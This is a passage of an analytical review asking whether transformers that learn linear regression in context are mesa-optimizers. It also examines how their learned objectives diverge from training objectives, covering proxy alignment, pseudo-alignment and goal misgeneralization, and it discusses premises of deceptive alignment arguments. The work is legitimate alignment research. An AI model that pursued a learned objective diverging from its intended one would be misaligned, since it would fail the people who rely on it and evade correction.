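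In 2023, Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues separately extracted a single vector for each of several tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, from a model's activity on few-shot prompts. When they added this vector to the model's internal state on a prompt without examples, the model performed the task. Hendel's group called it a task vector and Todd's group called it a function vector.

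Yin and Steinhardt (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, 2025) compared the two explanations in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they repeated a random sequence of tokens and measured how strongly each head, when a token appeared again, attended to the token that had followed it the first time. To find function-vector heads, they took prompts with ten examples and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task. A head scored highly if this made the right answer more probable.

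The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score didn't overlap at all in seven models, and shared only 5% to 15% of their members in the rest. But the two scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. An experiment that disables induction heads will therefore disable some function-vector behaviour too.

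To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top heads of one type but spared any that ranked in the top 2% for the other. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average over all tasks, which removes its information about the current prompt. On 19 language tasks, disabling the function-vector heads seriously reduced few-shot accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling the induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads.

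Much of the disagreement with Olsson's group arises because the groups measured different things. Olsson's score measures how much loss falls as a text goes on. On that score, the result reversed in all but the smallest models, and disabling induction heads did more harm than disabling function-vector heads. In-context learning in the broad sense and few-shot learning of a task thus seem to depend on partly different heads, even within one model.

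Induction heads may still matter for how few-shot learning develops. In the Pythia models, they appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and few-shot accuracy started to rise at around the same time. Function-vector heads appeared only around step 16,000, and many of them had been induction heads earlier. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

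Function vectors are hard to reconcile with the strong claim of Dai's group. In most of the models, adding one fixed vector at one layer, about a third of the way through the network, restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers. That looks more like telling later layers which task to do than like revising the weights of every layer. But the experiments don't show how the heads compute the vector from the examples. They might average something over the examples, weigh the possible tasks as in the Bayesian account, or even run a few steps of optimization.

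### Context as a change of weights

The idea of implicit fine-tuning returned in a more rigorous form when Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an exact result that doesn't require dropping the softmax. They studied an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is *W*. Let *a* be the attention output for a query without the context and *a* + δ the output with it. Running the block with the context then gives the same result as running it without the context and changing *W* by

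$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\|a\|^2}$$

This follows because multiplying Δ*W* by *a* gives *W*δ, exactly what the context would have added. For example, if *a* is (1, 0) and the context changes it to (1, 2), then *W* times (1, 2) equals (*W* + Δ*W*) times (1, 0). The change Δ*W* has rank one, meaning it is the product of a single column and a single row, and it is the smallest change to *W* that works. The full theorem covers stacks of such blocks and adds a second term, a vector that resembles the function vectors above.

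When the context arrives one token at a time, each token changes the equivalent weights a little more. Dherin and colleagues show that these changes have the form of gradient descent, with a separate loss for each token. But they also explain that any sequence of additive changes can be written in this form, so the result isn't the missing proof that language models optimize something in context.

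Gradient descent can produce an arbitrary sequence, such as 3, 7, 2. The first step adds 4, so we can define the first loss as −4*w*. The second step subtracts 5, so we can define the second loss as 5*w*. With a step size of 1, gradient descent from 3 then gives exactly this sequence. But we defined the losses from the steps, so they don't explain the steps. Neither loss has a minimum, so the process can't be approaching a solution. The per-token losses in the theorem are also linear.

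The theorem also holds for every prompt and for any weights, including the random ones a network has before training. This is the algebraic counterpart of the untrained baseline that Deutch's group used. The theorem even applies to recurrent networks, an older design that tends to be worse at in-context learning. When Dherin's group replaced attention with a recurrent layer, the equivalent weight changes stayed unstable as the context grew, whereas those of the attention layer shrank towards zero. Since the theorem fits good and bad in-context learners equally well, it can't explain why some are better than others.

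Another difference is that fine-tuning produces one new set of weights for all queries, while the theorem requires a different Δ*W* for each. The group could approximate these changes with a single fixed one, fitted to as many as 100 queries, but they tested this only on a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression.

To show that a model is optimizing an objective, researchers must be able to write the objective down before they see the updates and use it to predict them. The squared error meets this requirement for von Oswald's linear layer, where this single fixed loss predicts the outputs on new lists, the overshooting on large inputs and the effect of repeating the layer. Dherin's group also provide some evidence of this kind. In their trained network, the implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as those from explicit fine-tuning and reduced the test error at a similar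 rate. But that network, like von Oswald's layer, was trained on linear regression.

None of the experiments above identified an objective that passes this test in a pretrained language model. The comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning also used only models from 2023 or earlier with up to about 7 billion parameters, which are far smaller and less capable than the leading models of 2026. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the theorem and again finds a rank-one change, but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work. The direct evidence for learned optimization therefore still comes from networks trained on simple prediction tasks.

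## Do these transformers meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer?

A transformer that fits a linear model in several steps meets the 2019 definition only if "search" includes any repeated improvement of a candidate solution and an objective counts as "explicitly represented" even when it appears only in the formula for the update. The networks that qualify under this loose reading lack most of the properties that made mesa-optimizers worrying.

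### The definition, clause by clause

The space of candidates is the easiest part of the definition to check. If the regression transformer searches at all, it searches over values of *W*, the weights of the small linear model. Hubinger and colleagues don't name weights when they list what an optimizer might search through (outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar"), but their first example of an optimizer is a learning algorithm, which searches through parameters. So *W* should qualify.

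The regression transformer fits less well with the definition of a mesa-objective in "Risks from Learned Optimization", which is the criterion a mesa-optimizer uses to choose between possible outputs. The transformer can't score its output, because the query's *y* is missing. It adjusts *W* to fit the pairs it has, then multiplies the query's *x* by *W* to get the output.

It is more doubtful that these transformers perform internal search. A single linear layer starts from *W*₀, computes one change and uses the result, without comparing the new *W* to the old one. On large inputs, the learned step size overshoots, and the layer uses the new *W* even though it is worse. The missing comparison doesn't rule out search, because ordinary gradient descent doesn't include one either, and Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search. But gradient descent normally repeats its step many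 times, so a single step is a poor example of search, and a stack of six or seven layers is a somewhat better one.

The third clause is the hardest to judge. No part of the layer takes a candidate *W* and returns its loss. The layer computes only the gradient, so the objective is built into the form of the update. But a hand-written program for least-squares gradient descent may also compute only the gradient and never the loss, and most people would call that program an optimizer.

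Some evidence suggests that Hubinger and colleagues meant to include cases like this. Their description of what a neural network optimizer might look like mentions networks with gradient descent built in, and cites experiments in which recurrent networks learned optimization algorithms. But they also set aside meta-optimization, where the task itself is to produce a good optimizer. The 2022 regression experiments come fairly close to that, because every training example was a small learning problem. The later networks, trained only to predict the next vector, are better examples of optimization that the training task didn't explicitly call for.

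On the podcast AXRP (2021), Evan Hubinger explained why the definition concerns internals and not behaviour. He wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Because training selects among internal structures, that question is hard to answer without knowing what an optimizer looks like inside. The single linear layer is a difficult case for this approach, because researchers know all its weights and what each block does but still disagree about whether it is an optimizer.

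### Can the network take a different objective?

Most of that disagreement dates from a December 2022 discussion on LessWrong, where davidad called the gradient descent result strong evidence that mesa-optimizers are real. A reply defended this use of the term by citing the 2019 definition, which requires a learned model that runs an optimization algorithm on some objective. It argued that the trained transformers meet this definition because they run gradient descent, an optimization algorithm, on squared error, an objective.

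Nostalgebraist answered that the squared error isn't represented in the network at all. The argument depends on a distinction between programs that take any function and work out its derivative, and programs that compute one fixed formula, which happens to be the derivative of some function. Modern training software is of the first kind, so a researcher can change the loss in one line and the software derives the new gradients. The regression transformer is of the second kind and computes only the gradient formula for squared error.

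Suppose the input contains three pairs that all have *x* = 1, with *y* values of 1, 1 and 4. The *w* that minimizes the squared errors is their mean, 2, and the *w* that minimizes the absolute errors is their median, 1. At *w* = 1.5, the errors are 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5, which sum to −1.5, so a gradient step on the squared error raises *w*. A gradient step on the absolute error uses only the signs, +1, +1 and −1, which sum to +1, so it lowers *w*. A linear attention layer can't take the absolute-error step with any weights, because the step depends on the signs of the errors and the layer's values are linear functions of the tokens. Nostalgebraist thought someone could probably build a similar layer for absolute errors, but it would also have a single formula fixed in its weights.

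From this, nostalgebraist concluded that calling the network an optimizer is vacuous. If an optimizer need not be retargetable (able to take a different objective), then every program is one, since "you can always take any program" and pick a function that its behaviour maximizes. Hubinger and colleagues had noticed the same problem, pointing out that even a bottle cap's behaviour maximizes the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. This is one reason they looked at internal structure instead of behaviour.

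The premise about the network is right, at least for the loss function, but calling the objective vacuous goes too far. The bottle cap's objective predicts nothing, because whoever writes it down must already know what the cap does, whereas squared error did predict how the trained layer would behave in unfamiliar conditions. Nostalgebraist accepted something close to this, allowing that the transformers implement "gradient descent on squared error" if the phrase names one fixed procedure. The experiments don't show a general procedure that happens to be applied to squared error. Nostalgebraist added that if language models infer from the prompt what to optimize, these results can't explain how.

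The link post *Paper* describes the retargetability requirement as sensible but expresses uncertainty about where it draws the line. Suppose a transformer circuit could switch between three losses (absolute, squared and largest error) depending on the prompt. Would three be enough to meet the requirement? Or suppose the prompt had no effect, but researchers could switch the loss by editing one parameter inside the network. How much of a circuit can they edit before they have built a new one? The post suggests that there may be no clear cutoff, as with the word "agent".

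The existing constructions already differ in how far someone can redirect them:

- Changing the pairs in the input changes which *W* is best, in every network discussed here. The loss remains a squared error.
- In a single linear layer with *W*₀ = 0, doubling the block of the value matrix that reads *y* makes the layer fit 2*y* instead.
- In the mesa-layer, the purpose-built least-squares solver, the value vectors specify the targets and one learned number sets the penalty on large weights. Both are separate from the solver, so a change to either gives a new objective that the same solver then minimizes.

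Retargetability comes in degrees, and these networks have a little of it because they can solve many least-squares problems but nothing else. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, reports that transformers can also select between learning algorithms depending on the input, which is a step towards the three-loss circuit. The survey lists the mesa-objectives that transformers can support as a key unknown, and notes that researchers have hardly studied anything beyond simple supervised tasks.

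### Does it matter that the objective is harmless?

Another commenter granted that the network contains an optimization process, but denied that this is strong evidence for what people mean by mesa-optimizers. Much of the worry is about systems that seek power or resources because these help with almost any goal. That reasoning applies to objectives that score outputs by their predicted effects on the world, which the commenter called consequentialist, but not to minimizing (*x*² − 2)², which only finds the square root of 2. On this view, most functions are perfectly safe to optimize, including the fit of a linear model to ten data points.

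"Consequentialist" has a broad sense and a narrow one. Arbital's article *Consequentialist cognition* points out that an air conditioner is also an artifact that somebody selected for its future effect, cold air. The regression transformer qualifies in this broad sense, since training selected its weights because they led to accurate predictions. The commenter's objection depends on the narrow sense, in which the system itself predicts what would follow from each option and chooses accordingly. The regression transformer doesn't do this, and its calculation would be the same however much its prediction changed the world.

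The defender of davidad's wording thought it a mistake to reserve the word "optimizer" for power-seeking consequentialists, because ordinary training would then not qualify. Gradient descent on a network's weights doesn't usually evaluate real-world consequences either. This is a good point about the word, but the commenter was making a point about danger. Hubinger and colleagues partly agree with both. Their definition has no requirement about consequences, but they wrote that the optimizers of particular concern are those whose objectives and procedures "generalize to the real world".

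Davidad agreed that these mesa-optimizers are not consequentialists and only improve a fit to the data in the input. The reply was about what the result does to a longer argument. A sceptic about deceptive alignment might hold several premises, for example:

1. Training won't produce an internal optimization algorithm, because such algorithms are an inefficient or unlikely thing for a network to learn.
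2. Even if training did produce one, it would favour an optimizer that only tries to predict well over one that tries to change the world.

Davidad claimed that the result neutralizes the first premise but not the second. This version of the claim is much more modest than the original headline and easier to defend.

How far the result answers sceptics depends on why they doubted that networks could learn optimization. Some doubted it because optimization algorithms loop. A genome can encode a loop once and reuse it, whereas a plain feed-forward network needs separate weights for every pass. One forum writer who had relied on this contrast later accepted that it was apparently wrong. Another replied, suggesting that self-attention is already close to a gradient step, so each layer has very little to learn. This explanation answers the doubt about loops, but it also suggests that the result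 owes a lot to a match between attention and least squares, and other kinds of optimization may not have such a match.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a forum post from August 2022, makes a more careful version of the sceptic's case. It defines search as evaluating a number of candidates and returning the best. Human programmers like short programs, and search is often the shortest way to write down a solution. Gradient descent, however, chooses weights for a network with a fixed amount of computation, perhaps 50 sequential steps. Evaluating each candidate takes up computation that the network could have used for better direct rules. The post exempts tasks with few shortcuts, such as randomised mazes, where training might well select for search.

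The regression results do little to weaken this argument. Its author said in a comment that five steps of gradient descent over a billion parameters wouldn't be very "search-like", because most of the work would be done by whatever produced the starting point and the error signal. A transformer that takes six or seven steps over a much smaller linear model is no more search-like than that. The experiments show that training can find an internal optimization algorithm, but they don't refute the claim that it avoids algorithms that need a lot of computation, such as a planner that compares many possible futures.

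### Direct and amortized optimization

The dispute so far has been over what an optimizer contains. Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written at the AI company Conjecture, asks when the optimization happens. A direct optimizer works out a solution to each new problem when it meets it. An amortized optimizer has learned a map from problems to solutions, and simply applies the map. Producing the map is costly, but that cost is spread over all its later uses, hence the name. If *x* is a problem and *z* a candidate solution, the difference is roughly

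$$\text{direct:}\quad \hat z = \arg\min_z L(z, x) \qquad\qquad \text{amortized:}\quad \hat z = f_{\phi^*}(x), \quad \phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \ell\big(f_\phi(x_i),\, z_i^*\big)$$

On the left, each new *x* requires its own minimization. On the right, the only minimization is over the map's weights φ, and it happened during training, on problems *x*ᵢ with known solutions *z*ᵢ*. A chess program that searches through possible moves uses direct optimization, while a network that has learned from millions of games to output a good move without searching uses amortized optimization.

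Nearly all neural network training is amortized in this sense, including that of the regression transformers. Millidge describes mesa-optimization as the possibility that the learned map *f* contains a direct optimizer, because solving the problem when the input arrives is sometimes the best way to produce the answer. He mentions in-context linear regression as an early example of this "potentially happening".

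The distinction suggests testing whether more computation on the same problem improves the result. It should for a direct optimizer, but a learned map has no particular reason to improve when run again. The trained layer of von Oswald and colleagues behaves like a direct optimizer in this respect, since repeating it with slightly reduced updates kept lowering the loss. With full-sized updates it diverged, because its step size is amortized, meaning that training chose it for a single step on the average list. Training also chose the starting point *W*₀ and the matrix that preconditions the gradient.

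The regression transformer is therefore a mixture of the two. Millidge points out that AlphaGo was also a mixture, because it used learned networks to guide a search. The mixture makes it harder to say how much of the optimization the network does itself. In a single-layer transformer, training has supplied nearly everything except one pass over the data.

Millidge is interested in the distinction because of safety. Given enough computation, a direct optimizer can diverge arbitrarily far from its past behavior, whereas he expects an amortized one to stay near its training data. Least squares poses very little of this risk, because more computation can't improve *W* once it reaches the best fit. The range of solutions a direct optimizer can reach limits how dangerous it can be, and here it can reach only linear rules.

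He also doubted that powerful direct optimizers would fit inside a forward pass, which has a fixed length and no loops. Other researchers replied that nobody really knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs. Millidge left open the possibility that a model could carry out a search across many forward passes by writing intermediate results into its own output. The regression experiments provide no evidence about this possibility, because each prediction comes from a single pass.

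### Three test cases

Comparing three simple programs shows where the definitions differ. The first solves least squares in closed form, by inverting a matrix and multiplying. The second takes repeated gradient steps on the same loss. The third is a planner that takes a goal, predicts the results of several plans and picks the best.

| | Closed-form solver | Iterative solver | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
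| Tries or improves candidates | No | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts a different kind of objective | No | No | Yes |
| Solves each problem afresh | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scores options by predicted effects | No | No | Yes |

A network that plans counts as a mesa-optimizer under every definition. Hubinger and colleagues gave the concrete example of TreeQN, a game-playing network whose designers built a tree search into it. Experiments on regression can't show whether training alone produces networks that plan.

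The mesa-layer solves for the exact minimum of its loss in closed form, without searching through alternatives. In the comments on *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, the post's author remarked that Gauss–Jordan elimination, a standard way to solve linear equations, also computes the best answer without evaluating any alternatives, and that calling it search would be "quite strange". If search is essential, the mesa-layer isn't an optimizer, but a trained transformer that takes seven steps toward the same minimum without reaching it is one.

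The boundary between the two solvers is also less firm than the table suggests. Proposition 2 of *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, which the deep trained networks resemble, approximates the closed-form solution. Its layers build up *v* = *A*⁻¹*x*, where *A* is the regularised matrix from the least-squares formula. But this *v* is also the minimum of a quadratic function,

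$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,v^\top A\,v - x^\top v$$

and gradient descent on that function from *v* = 0 gives exactly the successive approximations of the Neumann series. One person can describe the layers as a truncated formula for an inverse. Another can describe them as a search over *v*, with an objective that isn't the prediction error. They would be describing the same arithmetic, so a definition that depends on whether the system "really" searches has no fact to settle the matter here.

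John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, avoids this problem by defining search as a process that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution that does well on it, by whatever means. Enumerating and scoring candidates is the brute-force version. General gradient descent counts as search because it accepts a very wide range of objectives, while Gauss–Jordan elimination and the regression transformers don't because they handle only one narrow class. When someone objected that this definition would include lookup tables and every other way of solving problems, the reply was that it excludes methods that work on only a few problems. Wentworth thinks this is the definition that matters for the 2019 arguments. He is probably right about the most alarming ones, in which a system applies general competence to the wrong goal, and that makes his definition close to nostalgebraist's.

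### Which readings the evidence satisfies

On the weakest reading of the definition, a model is a mesa-optimizer if training produces a forward pass equivalent to optimizing an inner objective. Von Oswald's group, Zheng and colleagues, and most other in-context learning researchers use this reading. A single linear layer trained on regression clearly satisfies it. The mesa-layer does not, despite its name, because its designers wrote the optimization in by hand.

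The deeper linear networks fit a loose reading of the 2019 definition. They refine an answer over several layers, and this can be described as reducing a fixed squared-error loss. The evidence for this is less complete than for a single layer, and weaker still for softmax transformers. There is no comparable evidence for pretrained language models.

None of the networks satisfies the stricter readings of the definition, because they can't take a new kind of objective and don't score their outputs by what would happen next. Someone who thinks a mesa-optimizer must do either of these can consistently accept every experimental result and deny that any of these networks is one.

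Some writers use the term even more narrowly. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing systems of many AI agents, describes mesa-optimization as learned models becoming internal optimizers with objectives that "diverge from specified training goals", and then cites studies of in-context learning as developing this hypothesis. Hubinger and colleagues did not require divergence, since they allowed that a mesa-optimizer could be robustly aligned.

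## Can the learned objective come apart from the training objective?

The learned objective can differ from the training objective, at least in small regression models, where the size of the gap is often easy to calculate. Machine-learning papers report several such gaps, but describe them as failures under distribution shift (test data that differ from the training data) rather than as inner alignment problems.

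The learned objective differs somewhat from the training objective from the start, because a network can't score its own prediction during a forward pass and can only fit the pairs already in its input. The in-context objective is therefore a proxy for the training objective, and it works well as long as new data resemble the training data in relevant ways.

### A penalty for the wrong amount of noise

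Suppose that each list has its own hidden number *w*, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each *y* equals *wx* plus random noise with variance σ². Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, show that the best possible predictor for such lists is ridge regression with a penalty equal to the noise variance. It chooses the *w* that minimizes

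$$\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2 + \sigma^2 w^2, \qquad\text{which is}\qquad \hat w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2}$$

If a list has four pairs, each with *x* = 1, the sum of *x*² is 4 and the *y* values are four noisy measurements of *w*. When σ² is 1, the best estimate is 4/5 of their average. Shrinking the average towards zero adds a small error but removes a larger amount of noise. An estimate that multiplies the average by *s* has an expected squared error of

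$$(1-s)^2 + \frac{s^2\sigma^2}{4}$$

This comes to 0.20 for *s* = 4/5 and 0.25 for the plain average. A network that has learned the best rule for these lists will keep multiplying the average by 4/5 when the noise changes, because its weights are fixed.

| Noise variance | Error of the trained rule | Error of the best rule for that noise | Error of always guessing zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
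| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.48 | 0.69 | 1.00 |

With a noise variance of 9, the best rule multiplies the average by 4/13, and the trained rule does worse than ignoring the examples. The higher noise is often detectable from the measurements themselves. For example, −2, −1, 5 and 6 are much too spread out for a noise variance of 1. But if the noise was the same throughout training, checking the spread would never have improved a prediction, so training did not favour a network that checks it.

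The training loss measures only prediction error and doesn't include the penalty. The in-context objective includes it because minimizing the penalized error gives the best predictions when σ² is 1. After the noise changes, the experimenters still want accurate predictions, but the network continues to minimize the old penalized error perfectly. This is a very small version of what Hubinger and colleagues worried about, a system whose capabilities generalize while its objective does not.

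This matters less in practice than in the example, because the example uses so little data. If the sum of *x*² were 400 instead of 4, the trained rule would have an error of 0.0224 at the higher noise level, compared with 0.0220 for the best rule. The example also describes an ideal rule, which real transformers only approximate.

### Inputs outside the training range

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out that extra noise changes the best answer to a given prompt. Changing only the inputs is a cleaner test because it changes the mix of prompts but not the best answer to each one.

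As described earlier, a single linear layer overshoots when its inputs are larger than those in training, which least squares would not do. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show why by deriving the layer's prediction after training on long lists, where Λ is the covariance of the training inputs and *M* is the number of pairs in the new list:

$$\hat y \approx x^\top \Lambda^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i x_i\Big)$$

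When the new inputs resemble the training inputs, the bracket is close to Λ*w*, so the stored Λ⁻¹ cancels the Λ and the prediction is right. If every input is *c* times larger, the bracket is close to *c*²Λ*w*. The stored Λ⁻¹ still cancels only the Λ, so the prediction is *c*² times the right answer, or four times if the inputs double. Unlike the error from the wrong penalty, this error doesn't shrink as the list gets longer.

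A least-squares solver avoids this error by calculating the inverse covariance from the list it is given. Zhang and colleagues also gave each training list its own covariance, but the layer's matrix is fixed, so it can only be a compromise between them. When the variances come from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the layer multiplies the right answer by λ/3 in a direction with variance λ. On average, it predicts a third of the right value, even on data like its training data.

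The length of the training lists is built into the weights too. With *d*-dimensional inputs that spread equally in all directions and training lists of *N* pairs, the layer scales its predictions by

$$\frac{1}{1 + (d+1)/N}$$

This caution makes sense for short lists of pairs, which are unreliable. But a layer trained on lists of ten pairs in ten dimensions would still predict only 48% of the right value even if given a million pairs.

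The same analysis shows that, on long lists, the layer copes with other changes, such as added label noise or queries from a different distribution. If the relationship isn't linear, the layer approaches the best linear fit. This agrees with *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, which reported that full transformers could still do regression when the prompts differed from the training data or the query differed from the examples. But according to Zhang's group, those transformers also failed when the inputs were rescaled.

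Larger networks are more robust to changes in the input distribution, but only within limits. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers on 20-dimensional inputs with equal variance in every direction. The transformers still performed well when the variances were unequal but had the same average scale, and failed when the variances were four or nine times larger. Training on inputs with varied covariances helped, but the networks were still less accurate than least squares at the largest scale.

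Ahuja and Lopez-Paz moved the average of every input coordinate from 0 to either 2, which they call a mild shift, or 4, which they call severe. In ten dimensions, this raises the typical length of an input vector from about 3 to about 7 or 13, so even the mild shift is fairly large. Transformers with 12 and 16 layers got worse gradually under the mild shift and showed no in-context learning under the severe one.

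They also tested a simpler network that averages over the examples and so ignores their order. It was less accurate than the transformers on familiar data and more erratic under the mild shift, even though ignoring order should suit regression, where order is irrelevant. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) also compared a transformer with a network that ignores order. Both performed about as well as least squares on lists of up to 50 examples, the longest used in training. In another test, the network that ignores order lost its ability to learn in context, while the transformer stayed closer to least squares.

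Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's most relevant result for inner alignment is that a network's ranking on familiar data didn't predict its ranking on shifted data. They proved what the best network does on prompts like those in training, and they expect behaviour on other prompts to depend on the architecture, the training algorithm and the loss. Hubinger and colleagues had made the same point about objectives, calling it unidentifiability. When many objectives fit the training data equally well, most networks that score well will have an unintended one.

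### Fitting the wrong pairs

The most instructive mismatch comes from the seven-layer transformer in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. Its first layer joins each vector to the one before it, and in the training sequences every such pair is an example of the rule.

After training, von Oswald's group gave the network a few-shot regression task. The input alternated between questions *x* and their answers *y*, with *y* = *Wx* for a new hidden matrix *W*. The network still paired all neighbours, so *n* examples gave it *n* correct pairs and *n* − 1 spurious ones, each joining an answer to the next question.

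The list (1, 3), (2, 6), (5, 15) shows what this does to a least-squares fit. After the first example, the fit correctly gives *w* = 3. The second example also adds the spurious pair (3, 2), which lowers the estimate to 1.5. The third also adds the spurious pair (6, 5), and the estimate becomes 1.68, so the prediction for a query of 4 is about 6.7 instead of 12.

In the experiments, the questions were random vectors with mean zero, so the spurious pairs partly cancel as the list grows. On average they add nothing to the products of inputs and targets, but they double the total size of the inputs, so the least-squares fit approaches *W*/2 and predicts half the right value. When the list is short, the spurious pairs haven't yet averaged out, which is probably why the transformer's error rose briefly before it began to fall. Large language models sometimes show the same pattern, known as early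 ascent.

Von Oswald's group checked their explanation by fitting ordinary least squares to the same mixture of correct and spurious pairs. The error curve was similar, including the initial rise. This is good evidence that the transformer's errors came from the spurious pairs rather than from a failure to fit the data well.

They reduced the harm without changing the network's weights. They used prompt tuning to train a single new token, choosing its vector to lower the regression error. Placing this token between examples separated each answer from the next question, and performance improved considerably. A second trained token at the start of the input seemed to help further with the first few examples.

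It's less clear that the network departed from its *training* objective. Training scored predictions of every token, whereas the few-shot test scored only the answers. Suppose the test had scored every token and the vectors have an average squared length of 1. Predicting each token by multiplying the previous one by *W* gives an average squared error of 0 on the answers and 2 on the questions, or 1.0 per token overall. Using *W*/2 instead lowers the overall average to 0.75, the minimum for any single matrix.

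An even better predictor would use *W* after a question and guess zero after an answer, for an error of 0.5. The network therefore falls short of the training objective, though its regression error overstates by how much. The rest of that error arises because the experimenters changed the task. In the noise example the task stayed the same, so it is the clearer case of an objective that suited only the training data.

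### How the cases fit the 2019 categories

Hubinger and colleagues divided pseudo-alignment into three kinds. The floor-sweeping robot shows the first, proxy alignment. In approximate alignment, the mesa-objective is nearly the base objective, but the network can't represent the base objective exactly. In suboptimality alignment, the mesa-objective is wrong, and the system behaves well only because it is bad at pursuing it. Their example is a robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans the room because it mistakenly believes that this destroys the dirt, and it would stop if it learned that the dirt still exists.

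The spurious pairs are the closest match to proxy alignment. Fitting all neighbours led to good predictions on the training sequences, but not after the format changed. The wrong noise penalty is a proxy in much the same way.

Hubinger's group also suggested why training might favour proxies. Working out at run time what leads to a high score takes computation. If the relationship is stable, training can build the answer into the network's objective instead. The regression tasks had stable facts of this kind: the noise had variance 1, neighbours formed pairs, and the inputs had a fixed covariance.

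"Risks from Learned Optimization" predicted that pressure to compute quickly would make the learned objective more likely to differ from the training objective. A transformer's number of layers strictly limits how many steps it can compute in sequence. The single linear layer can take only one step, so it has to store the inverse covariance, while the deeper GPT-2-style networks performed better on new covariances. This fits the prediction, but the deeper networks also had softmax attention and feed-forward layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

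Approximate alignment is harder to pin down. The single layer's prediction is exactly what results from minimizing

$$w^\top \Lambda\, w - \frac{2}{M}\sum_i y_i\,(w^\top x_i)$$

This is the average squared error, up to a constant, with the covariance of the training inputs in place of the covariance of the actual list. The layer can therefore be described as perfectly optimizing an approximate objective. It can also be described as optimizing the true squared error poorly, by taking a single gradient step preconditioned by Λ⁻¹. Hubinger and colleagues would count only the first description as a misaligned objective. The same ambiguity arises for the linear layer studied by Zheng and colleagues, which on average predicted a fifth of the right value. The 2019 categories depend on separating a system's objective from the procedure that optimizes it, but one layer of attention stores both in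 the same few numbers.

None of these experiments produced clear suboptimality alignment, but the four noisy measurements can illustrate it. Suppose a network had the objective of fitting its examples as closely as possible, with no penalty, but took only one gradient step from zero. With the right step size, it would stop at 4/5 of the average, where its prediction error is 0.20, the lowest possible. It would predict well only because it stopped optimizing early. A second step would take it to 24/25 of the average and raise the prediction error to 0.23, and further steps would bring that error to 0.25.

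### Wrong objective or poor fit?

A sceptic can reply that all this is ordinary statistics. A hand-written ridge regression program with its penalty fixed at 1 would make the same mistakes on noisier data, and nobody would call it misaligned. The remedy is also ordinary, since training on more varied data usually helps.

This is partly right, but the distinction between a wrong objective and a poor fit is still meaningful. In the maze with blue doors, an agent that heads straight for red objects fails differently from one that blunders into walls. Similarly, a regression network with the wrong objective would make the particular errors expected from pursuing some other objective, and would get better at that other objective when given more data or computation.

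Some of the failures above don't meet this standard. When Zhang and colleagues gave their GPT-2-style networks longer lists than any in training, the error rose sharply. They conjecture that the networks were using position vectors that training had never updated and that still held random values. If so, the networks were malfunctioning, and no alternative objective would explain their answers. The collapse under the severe shift that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested may be similar, because nobody has proposed an objective that the transformers were still minimizing.

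The spurious pairs come much closer to showing a learned objective that differs from the training objective. Von Oswald's group wrote down the alternative objective, a least-squares fit to all neighbouring pairs, and it reproduced the shape of the error curve. Separating the pairs then improved performance, as it should if their explanation is right. The evidence would be stronger if it covered individual predictions as well as average error. For a given list, the fit with spurious pairs gives one specific wrong answer, and the network should give roughly the same answer.

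Similar tests could distinguish objectives that look identical in training. For example, two networks could both multiply the average of the four measurements by 4/5, one by minimizing the penalized error exactly and the other by taking a single gradient step on the unpenalized error.

| Test | Exact minimum with penalty | One step without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Training lists | 0.80 of the least-squares estimate | 0.80 |
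| Inputs twice as large | 0.94 | 3.20 |
| Computation repeated once on the training lists | 0.80 | 0.96 |

No amount of data like the training lists could distinguish these networks, but either of the other two tests would immediately. These tests work only because we can write down both candidate objectives in advance. Distinguishing objectives is much harder in a trained agent, where researchers call the corresponding failure goal misgeneralization. It is harder still in a language model, for which nobody has identified an in-context objective.

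*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* identifies one possible cause of early ascent in language models, but its few-shot inputs had no separators between examples until the researchers added one. Prompts for language models usually contain arrows, labels or line breaks that mark where each example ends, so early ascent in those models could easily have a different cause.

A model can misinterpret an ambiguous prompt and still do well on its training objective. Suppose a user gives the example "table => table", intending a translation into French, and the model goes on to copy English words. This is not what the user wanted, but copying may be the likelier continuation in ordinary text. To show that a language model's in-context objective differs from next-token prediction, researchers would have to find text that the model predicts worse than it could, with errors that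 follow from an objective they specified beforehand.

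## What happens when the learned algorithm pursues reward?

A regression transformer's predictions don't affect the data it learns from, whereas the actions of an agent that learns from reward determine both the reward it gets and what it finds out. If a network runs this kind of learning process internally, its choices depend on the results of earlier ones, which brings it closer to the consequentialist optimizers described earlier. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described research on such networks as the closest to producing mesa-optimizers.

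### Learning from reward with fixed weights

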